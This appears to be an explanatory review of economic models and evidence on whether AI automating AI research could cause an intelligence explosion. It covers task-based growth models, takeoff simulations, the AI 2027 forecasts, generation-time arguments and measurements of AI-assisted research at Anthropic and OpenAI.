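In the growth model, enough weak AI researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks this is wrong. He points out that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

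Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires fast enough progress in both AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can do. If efficiency soars but AI can still do only half the tasks, the people doing the other half become the bottleneck, because research requires every task. At the elasticity of substitution between tasks that he uses, 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise research output only about sixfold, even if all the people moved to the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. Research can therefore keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks.

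If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, it can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them. If those chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers, total output can never exceed that of 1,000 researchers plus the human staff, however many tasks AI learns. Efficiency gains act like population growth because they enlarge the workforce.

Tadepalli therefore calculates two versions of r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. The lower one determines whether progress eventually accelerates, however high the other is.

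The efficiency return is the growth of AI efficiency divided by the growth of research staff. Staff at leading developers has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. To estimate efficiency growth, Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate based on the falling cost of getting a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, and the rest to three estimates based on training. The resulting return is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A reduction of about 6% would bring it down to the threshold of 1.

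The four efficiency estimates differ widely. The test-cost figure alone would give a return of 1.36, while the lowest of the others would give about 0.1 because it counts only improvements that help models of every size equally. Researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on models getting larger, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips could not count on repeating them. Chan and colleagues suspect for the same reason that past data overstate r, but they also note that most estimates omit improvements made after a model's initial training, and that including these would raise r.

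To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. His estimate of the capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

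Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. In 49% of them, the efficiency and capability returns both exceeded 1. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on which estimates he included and how he weighted them. The firmer finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

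Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments. Chips in the model only run AI researchers, so his result doesn't address the objection that those researchers would have too few chips to test their ideas. When he counts experiment compute among the research inputs, as he does at the upper end of his range for input growth, the central efficiency return drops to 0.8. The model also leaves out some reasons to expect faster progress. It never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as only a more efficient worker.

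### Tasks that resist automation

In Tadepalli's model, people cause a bottleneck of the kind that Jones and Tonetti (2026) call a weak link in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model of the American economy, every task is essential, and the scarcest one limits total output. Their baseline elasticity between tasks is 0.3, lower than Tadepalli's. If machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy, total output would rise by less than a fifth.

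The same reasoning applies inside a laboratory. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly, while a person still decides which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Anthropic's tests of Claude's judgement also suggest that such decisions are the weak link.

How much a weak link limits research output depends on whether people can move to it. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at 95% of research tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises only 3.6-fold if researchers all stay in their current jobs. If all the researchers AI has replaced can move to the remaining 5% of tasks, Tadepalli's formula gives a 72-fold rise. Research staff probably fall between these two cases, since an engineer who no longer writes code doesn't automatically become good at choosing research directions.

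In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation also produces new ideas, which lead to further automation. In a simulation based on the past record of American business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth becomes explosive around 2060, forty years after the simulation starts, but only if every essential task is eventually automated. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. Their forecasts cover the whole economy, including nursing and construction, so they are better evidence about how slowly an acceleration might spread than about how quickly an AI company could automate its own, mostly digital, research.

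For AI research itself, the speed of automation may matter more than the exact strength of the weak links. Replacing the elasticity of 0.61 with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 lowers Tadepalli's central capability return from 3.45 to 1.9, which is still well above 1. Chan and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

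Task length is a doubtful measure of difficulty. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. AI could learn to complete ever longer tasks of this kind and still be poor at choosing which tasks are worth doing. Tadepalli's estimate of how much work lies in long tasks also rests on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

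*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests a different pattern, in which research ideas are like apples at different heights. Each new AI model can reach a little higher than the last and quickly picks what it can reach. Progress jumps, then slows until people or a better model can reach the next apples. On this view, a competitor would face sudden advances separated by quieter periods, and might mistake the first advance for the start of an explosion or a quiet period for the end of one.

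### Scarce data

Models also need training data. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Demonstrations by human experts may be of little use to a system that already outperforms them.

Developers have partly escaped this limit in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a model's own attempts. AI research suits this method quite well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment. Ho and Whitfill say they would think an explosion less likely if most past software progress turned out to come from better data. They add that even then, AI could help by filtering text, inventing problems and building practice environments.

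So the need for data may confine an acceleration to certain subjects more than it prevents one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow abilities, such as optimising AI programs, from broad abilities that are useful across the economy. An AI company's progress could accelerate in narrow abilities and be much slower in broad ones. Rival developers would then fall behind quickly, while a drug company might notice little change in the AI it could buy.

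### How close today's systems are

All these estimates concern a future in which AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do part of the work. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They calculate that, to sustain an acceleration, a one-point gain in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The speed-ups that AI engineers report suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

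Chan and colleagues base their judgement that AI has not yet crossed the threshold on this analysis. The calculation is rough, and engineers can misjudge how much a tool helps them. The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the effect of the latest models may be closer to 15%.

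## How much progress could fit into a year

An acceleration that sustains itself could still be modest. To estimate its size, Davidson and Houlden ran their growth model forward from the day a developer hands all its research to AI. They assume that by then AI can replace each of the developer's human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies its research labour by 900. They also assume that the number of chips stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

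They measure the outcome in years of progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace, and assume that half of that progress came from better software and half from more computing power. With chips fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so fitting three years of progress into one requires six years' worth of software improvement.

The simulation has four uncertain inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
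|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Strength of the change in pace (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up applies from the first day of full automation. After that, the pace rises only while r is above 1, and r falls steadily until it reaches zero at the limit of software. They drew values from these ranges many times and counted how often a lot of progress fitted into a short period:

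| Progress at the 2020–2024 pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They advise trusting the estimates to at most one significant figure, which gives about a 60% chance of three years of AI progress in one year and about a 20% chance of ten. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either a software improvement of about 30 orders of magnitude or a new kind of AI that didn't depend on effective compute in the same way.

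OpenAI went from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, to ChatGPT in three years, and then to o3, a model trained to reason through hard problems, in another three. The simulated developer would make a leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to o3, but from a much higher starting point, since its systems already match its research staff. Six years of progress is roughly a million-fold gain in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to suggest that such a gain could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million far more capable ones, each thinking four times as fast as before.

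The one-year results depend less on feedback than the four-month results do. If software progress stayed at its initial speed for a year, a speed-up of 6 would be enough for three years of overall progress, and a speed-up of 20 would be enough for ten. In the range that Davidson and Houlden use, the initial speed-up exceeds 6 about 60% of the time and 20 about 17% of the time. These figures almost exactly match their results, even though this calculation ignores r and the limits of software. Over four months, a constant speed would give only a 21% chance of three years of progress and no chance of ten.

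So the 60% figure is still worth taking seriously for a reader who doubts that r is above 1, but much less so for one who doubts the initial speed-up.

### Which inputs are guesses

The estimate of the initial speed-up is based largely on the views of five AI researchers, who were asked how much faster AI would improve with this workforce. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5, which corresponds to about 10 times for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total came to 28. Davidson and Houlden settled on 8, partly because weaker AI systems will have found some of the easy improvements before full automation arrives.

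Their growth model gives a 15-fold speed-up. Having thirty times as many researchers raises the pace of research only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips, and having them think thirty times faster raises it another 5.5-fold. But this calculation gives labour a weight of one-half in research. With the one-third that Ho and Whitfill inferred from OpenAI's spending, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 6, just about what is needed to fit three years of progress into one.

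The estimate of r starts at 1.4, based on data from computer vision. A series of adjustments, several of which are judgements, raises it to 4 and then lowers it to 1.2. Any one of the larger adjustments could move it across the threshold of 1. For p, Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

The estimate of how much software can improve before it reaches its limits is the weakest input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the human brain performs about 10^24 calculations in thirty years of learning. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28, so AI could become around 10,000 times more efficient at learning before it matched a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they widen this to between 100 and 1 million times.

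Davidson and Houlden then add four to ten more for improvements on the brain. A person takes in perhaps a billion pieces of information in thirty years, far too few to train a network the size of the brain by the rules that work best for language models. AI could also study only relevant material, use learning methods that biology rules out and share what one copy knows with all the others. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that the brain isn't the limit, but the sizes of the gains are guesses. The largest recorded gain they found was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

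### What a fixed number of chips leaves out

A real developer would probably keep adding chips. At the 2020 to 2024 pace, more computing power would directly add half a year of progress each year, which is small compared with the software gains. The indirect effect could be larger, because extra chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, doubling both would make software improve about one and a half times as fast.

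AI could also increase the supply of chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a loop in which AI workers earn money, their owners spend it on more chips, and those chips run more and better AI workers. In its example, three years' worth of software progress happens in one year and turns 10 million digital workers into about 270 million. The number of chips doubles the next year, which raises the total to 540 million. People who think this hardware loop matters most tend to expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, while those who put more weight on software expect a burst lasting 3 to 12 months, with the hardware loop taking over later.

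The simulation also starts the speed-up abruptly, whereas AI is already speeding up research. In a variant where the speed-up builds over five years, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of fitting in ten rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the higher r and more distant limits they used because this variant starts from less advanced software. Since a different starting date can change the result this much, the model gives a firm only a loose estimate of how likely the worst cases are.

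### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, one American company automates its research and reaches superintelligence soon afterwards. The scenario's takeoff forecast uses a different method, which co-author Eli Lifland explained on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

The forecast has four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, an AI that does all of a developer's programming. The second is an AI that also matches the best human researchers, the third is one that far surpasses them, and the fourth is superintelligence, which far surpasses people at almost every kind of mental work. For each step between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long the company's human staff would need without any help from AI, then divided that time by the speed-up that AI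 provides. In an example that Lifland gave from memory, the step from the first milestone to the second would take people about three years, but a superhuman coder makes research five times as fast, so it takes about seven months. The full version also lets the speed-up grow between milestones. Like Davidson and Houlden's simulation, it holds chips fixed.

Lifland considers the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask about them. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo supplied some of the numbers, and Lifland extrapolated from them to the later steps.

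The median forecast was eight months from a superhuman coder to an AI that far surpasses human researchers, and *AI 2027* assumes another five months from there to superintelligence. That is ten years of progress in 13 months by Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion. Their simulation gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that. The two forecasts therefore overlap, but the middle case in *AI 2027* is fairly extreme by Davidson and Houlden's estimates.

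The AI Futures Project has since moved towards slower takeoffs. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) gives a longer median takeoff than *AI 2027* and a 38% chance of one as fast as the *AI 2027* median. The model focuses on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Lifland estimated on the AXRP podcast that unlimited programming labour would speed up research only about 15-fold, because programmers would still be waiting for chips and good ideas. Better taste helps more because it gets more out of each experiment, so taste that is five times better yields five times as much useful research from the same chips.

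Taste can produce an explosion by itself only if it improves quickly enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the next tenfold gain in software efficiency needs ten times as much accumulated research as the last, but the last gain made taste only five times better, progress slows. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's newer model, each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before when only taste improves. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. The newer model can still produce fast takeoffs because it also includes growing computing power and better coding.

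With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because AI might speed up chip design and production, which the model omits. Kokotajlo also leaned towards faster takeoffs, but said that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about particular inputs.

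Most of the change in the revisions so far came from building a different model, since nobody has yet observed a takeoff. The expected start of takeoff has also moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI had been advancing at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. This supports the scenario's account of the lead-up to automation, but it can't test the much faster progress the scenario describes afterwards.

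### If the gains run out early

Erdil and Barnett (2025) expect much less progress from software alone. They doubt that an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, according to Davidson and Houlden. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would amount to roughly one year of progress. A developer with the median speed-up of 8 would make that progress in about three months. A rival still moving at the old pace would fall a further nine months behind, which is serious but within the range that companies already survive.

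A shortage of chips for experiments could cause such an early end. The hundredfold gain for GPT-2-level models shows that software can improve more than tenfold, but researchers made that gain while their supply of chips was growing quickly, so it is weak evidence about what they could do with a fixed supply.

The disagreement is also narrower than "one factor of ten" against "six to sixteen" suggests. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, r begins at 1.2 and falls to 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, or just under two factors of ten. Progress slows from then on. Davidson and Houlden expect that the developer would still be moving fast enough to gain several more factors of ten before it stopped, which Erdil and Barnett doubt.

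### Why the time between generations matters

Equations like Davidson and Houlden's treat improvement as continuous, which is why they can produce infinitely many doublings in a finite time if nothing lowers r. But AI improves in steps. A system has to design a successor, and the developer has to train and deploy it, before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time approaches zero.

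If each successor takes three months, four will arrive in the first year and forty in the first ten years. Each may be vastly better than the last, but the total improvement over any finite period will still be finite.

Now suppose the first successor takes 3 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ..., never exceeds six months, so infinitely many successors would arrive within that time. Ability would grow without limit even if each successor added the same small amount.

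The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If the successors take 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months, and the *n*th takes 3/*n* months, the intervals approach zero. But the first ten successors take about 9 months, the first hundred about 16 and the first thousand about 22, and the total grows without limit. Ord proves that progress becomes unlimited in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an unlimited one.

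Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI would really become infinitely capable, and neither condition is likely to hold for long. The theorem is useful in practice because it separates how much each successor improves from how long it takes to arrive, which a doubling time combines.

A great deal of progress can fit into a year even if the time between generations is fixed. If four successors arrive three months apart and improve effective compute 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, the total improvement for the year is about 33,000-fold. That is about four and a half years of progress at a rate of tenfold a year. Ord also points out that running research at ten times human speed would produce a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the curve.

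Even so, he thinks the generation time probably has a minimum. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such changes soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same. Better methods for the first stage of training take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. In the explosion he sketches, growth speeds up while AI shortens the generation time, holds at a fast, steady rate once that time reaches its minimum, and slows as ability nears a ceiling.

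The effect of a floor is easy to calculate if every successor doubles effective compute. Let the generation time start at three months and halve each time until it reaches the floor:

| Shortest possible generation | Successors in the first year | Gain in effective compute | Years of progress at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 16-fold | 1.2 |
| 1 month | 9 | 512-fold | 2.7 |
| Half a month | 16 | about 66,000-fold | 4.8 |

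The doubling is only an illustration, but the rows differ widely. Under these assumptions, a developer that could never shorten its cycle would make little more than ordinary progress.

### Shortening the training run

Chan and colleagues put a large training run at three months or more, which makes training time an obvious candidate for the minimum time an advance takes. Besides improving a model it has already trained, a developer can use efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new method halves the computing needed, the developer can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

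Davidson and Houlden tested how much the second option would slow progress. In one variant of their simulation, training runs must halve in length each time the pace of software progress doubles. In a typical explosion in their model, the pace doubles after about five doublings of software. Shortening the runs uses up one more, for a total of about six. With retraining, the simulation gives a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 19% chance of ten, compared with 56% and 17% without it. Retraining doesn't lower the odds, because when progress slows, the developer can let its runs grow longer again, which softens the slowdown.

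That result suggests that progress could be fast, but it assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter. If a run takes three months at first and the pace of progress then rises 16-fold, the run has to finish in under six days. The variant leaves out the minimum run length that Ord expects, so it shows that progress can be fast despite retraining if runs can become that short, but not that they can.

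In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasting model to simulate the leading developer's training run, because a software improvement doesn't make AI more capable until the developer has trained a new system with it. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely and the typical takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also set a minimum of six months between full automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at almost everything in a quarter of his simulations, in case real research contains delays that the forecasting model leaves out.

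Other changes had the opposite effect. After seeing evidence from a forthcoming test, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. He and Kokotajlo still expect takeoff to be faster than the model predicts.

### How much warning a rival would get

A company six months behind its rival is two generations behind if each generation takes three months, six if each takes one month, and twelve if each takes half a month. Its staff and delay may be the same in every case, but with shorter cycles the leader has had many more chances to build on its own results.

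If generation times could not fall below three months, a rival that learned of the first successor would have three months before the second. That is enough time to change its research priorities or look for a partner, but not to build a data centre. If generation times kept halving instead, all the later successors would arrive within three months of the first, and a company that waited for a second or third confirmation would have used up most of its time to respond.

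This assumes that the rival can see each successor when it appears. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's internal systems were often at least a few months ahead of what outsiders could see. If that delay were three months and a new generation arrived every month, customers and competitors would see a model three generations old. On AXRP, Lifland said that a closer race would probably shrink the delay, and that he now considers a close race more likely than he did when he and his colleagues wrote the scenario.

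Watching the growth rate wouldn't fully solve the problem either. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. Yet Ord shows that this kind of growth never approaches infinity by any fixed date. No finite series of measurements can show which kind of growth is under way without strong assumptions about what comes next. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for the first stage of training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. If a developer's reported time fell from three months to one, a rival would know that its six-month delay had gone from two generations to six, possibly before the difference showed in any product.

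## What measurements inside AI companies show

The forecasts so far describe a developer that has handed all its research to AI, which no developer has done yet. But some companies have begun to measure what happens when AI does part of the work. In November 2026, METR published its study of Anthropic, and OpenAI published figures on its research agents and on how well its models predict text. At both companies, AI was doing far more of the work than it had in the spring. It is harder to tell how much faster this made the models improve.

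### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, code counts and spending on AI agents. They also saw records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies it examines give it access and free use of their models.

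The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite of benchmark scores that Cunningham and colleagues also used. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

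Most of the team had not expected this. Because ideas are getting harder to find, a large acceleration would probably require an unusually large increase in some input other than training compute. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates Davidson and Houlden used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The estimate also depends on how analysts handle the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices and falls to 1.4 when METR adds other developers' models. METR concedes that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace, a rival six months behind trails by about 11 months of progress at that earlier pace. The gap would be under 7 months at 1.1 times and over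 17 at 2.9.

People outside Anthropic could not see part of the acceleration. Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold speed-up when it released a model called Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models had finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reports.

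Anthropic's public statements had also lagged behind events. METR compared the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

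### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that training compute was not growing fast enough to explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the added speed, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. METR is very uncertain about this share and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

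The published evidence for the 80% is thin. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

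The growth model used to study software explosions illustrates the second problem. Suppose employees were 12 times as productive, labour had a weight of one-third in research and the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same. Research input would then rise about 2.3-fold. If λ were 0.5, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the pace of progress would rise only 1.5-fold. Employees' claims of a 12-fold productivity gain can therefore be sincere, and even correct, when the company is progressing much less than twice as fast as before.

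METR's original report of about 100 pages may contain better evidence in the parts Anthropic redacted, which include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

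Outsiders have proposed other explanations. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later. The frontier as a whole has not sped up fourfold, as it might have if these were two separate accelerations in a row. Perhaps Anthropic got the same gain from the same training method, but later.

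This explanation fits METR's finding that the acceleration is smaller once other developers' models are included, and its view that something besides AI assistance mattered in late 2025. It is less convincing for the following year, for which METR had internal data that nostalgebraist had not seen. If a new training method caused the acceleration, Anthropic could be moving at a faster but steady pace in 2027, whereas if AI assistance caused it, research should speed up further as the assistants improve.

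The shape of the trend is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the scores quite well. A competitor would want to know whether there was such a jump, because a company may not be able to repeat one.

Fully autonomous work was still the smaller part of AI's contribution, though METR saw signs that it would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

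### Why more code doesn't mean equally faster research

Some other company figures have risen much more than twofold. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. By the company's own measure, Claude led 1% of research work in March 2026 and 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

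Code is only one input to research. METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how much more research an Anthropic employee gets done because of the extra code. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, applies several standard economic models, and finds in all of them that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. As an illustration, if research output grew with the cube root of code and everything else stayed the same, eight times the code would yield twice the research. Kwa stresses that the conclusion is his own and that some colleagues disagree. If agents write longer programs for the same job, the true gain is smaller.

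The share of work that Claude leads measures who directs the work. It could rise quickly without the company's best model improving much sooner, if researchers handed over their least important projects or Claude took on extra projects that nobody had time for. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the first quarter of the work may be much easier to hand over than the last quarter.

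Task success is closer to a measure of ability, but it depends on which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI warns that changes in what they delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers will get more successes from the same model as they learn what agents are good at, but may get fewer if they trust a new model with harder problems.

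Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, which the averages don't show. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of assignments to launch one, and 25% of assignments that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A project that needs all three kinds of work would be most likely to fail at the last two.

OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, a gain of about two-thirds per person. That is far below the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's polls, although the questions and the companies differ. Asking people what they would sacrifice may be a better guide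 than asking them to rate their own productivity, but losing colleagues for three months is easier to bear than losing them permanently.

By OpenAI's own figures, its researchers' use of agents rose elevenfold, from the equivalent of half an eight-hour working day per researcher per day to 5.7 such days. Yet on OpenAI's version of the capability index, frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year, which starts in late 2024. These numbers come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

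| Measure | Earlier | Later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day at Anthropic | 2021–2024 average | Second quarter of 2026 | 8-fold |
| Research work led by Claude | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | 26-fold |
| Agent working days per OpenAI researcher per day | 0.5 (May 2026) | 5.7 (October 2026) | 11-fold |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | 2-fold |
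| Growth of Anthropic's index scores | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Growth of frontier index scores, Epoch's estimate against OpenAI's | 14 points a year | 16.4 points a year | 1.2-fold |

The last row is only a rough measure of acceleration because it compares two versions of the index over overlapping periods. Even so, a competitor who judged OpenAI's pace by its use of agents would be badly misled. Much of the agents' work may also take time to contribute to a model that scores well on benchmarks.

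Coming up with new ideas may be the slowest part of AI research to change. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with important insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

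### Naam's objection

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google, undermine the best-known forecasts of rapid takeoff. Many of those forecasts rely on METR's time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the task lengths METR measures on benchmarks with what agents manage in real work inside AI companies.

He finds that agents can handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. The task lengths inferred from the capability index are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the measured figures. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

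Naam blames the gap partly on the benchmarks' reliance on automatic scoring. He also finds that at the 80% level, OpenAI's real-task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the error was getting larger.

The forecasters had anticipated some of the gap, as Naam acknowledges. METR times its tasks with generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the project might work up to ten times faster. The *AI 2027* team also warned that real work could differ considerably from benchmark work. But a tenfold difference is too small to explain a 33-fold or 41-fold gap.

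A constant gap would delay a takeoff but not prevent it. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or about 22 months at the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used. A delay of almost two years would matter a great deal to a firm choosing when to build a data centre or sign a long contract. A widening gap would matter more, so Naam's claim about growth is the more important part of his argument.

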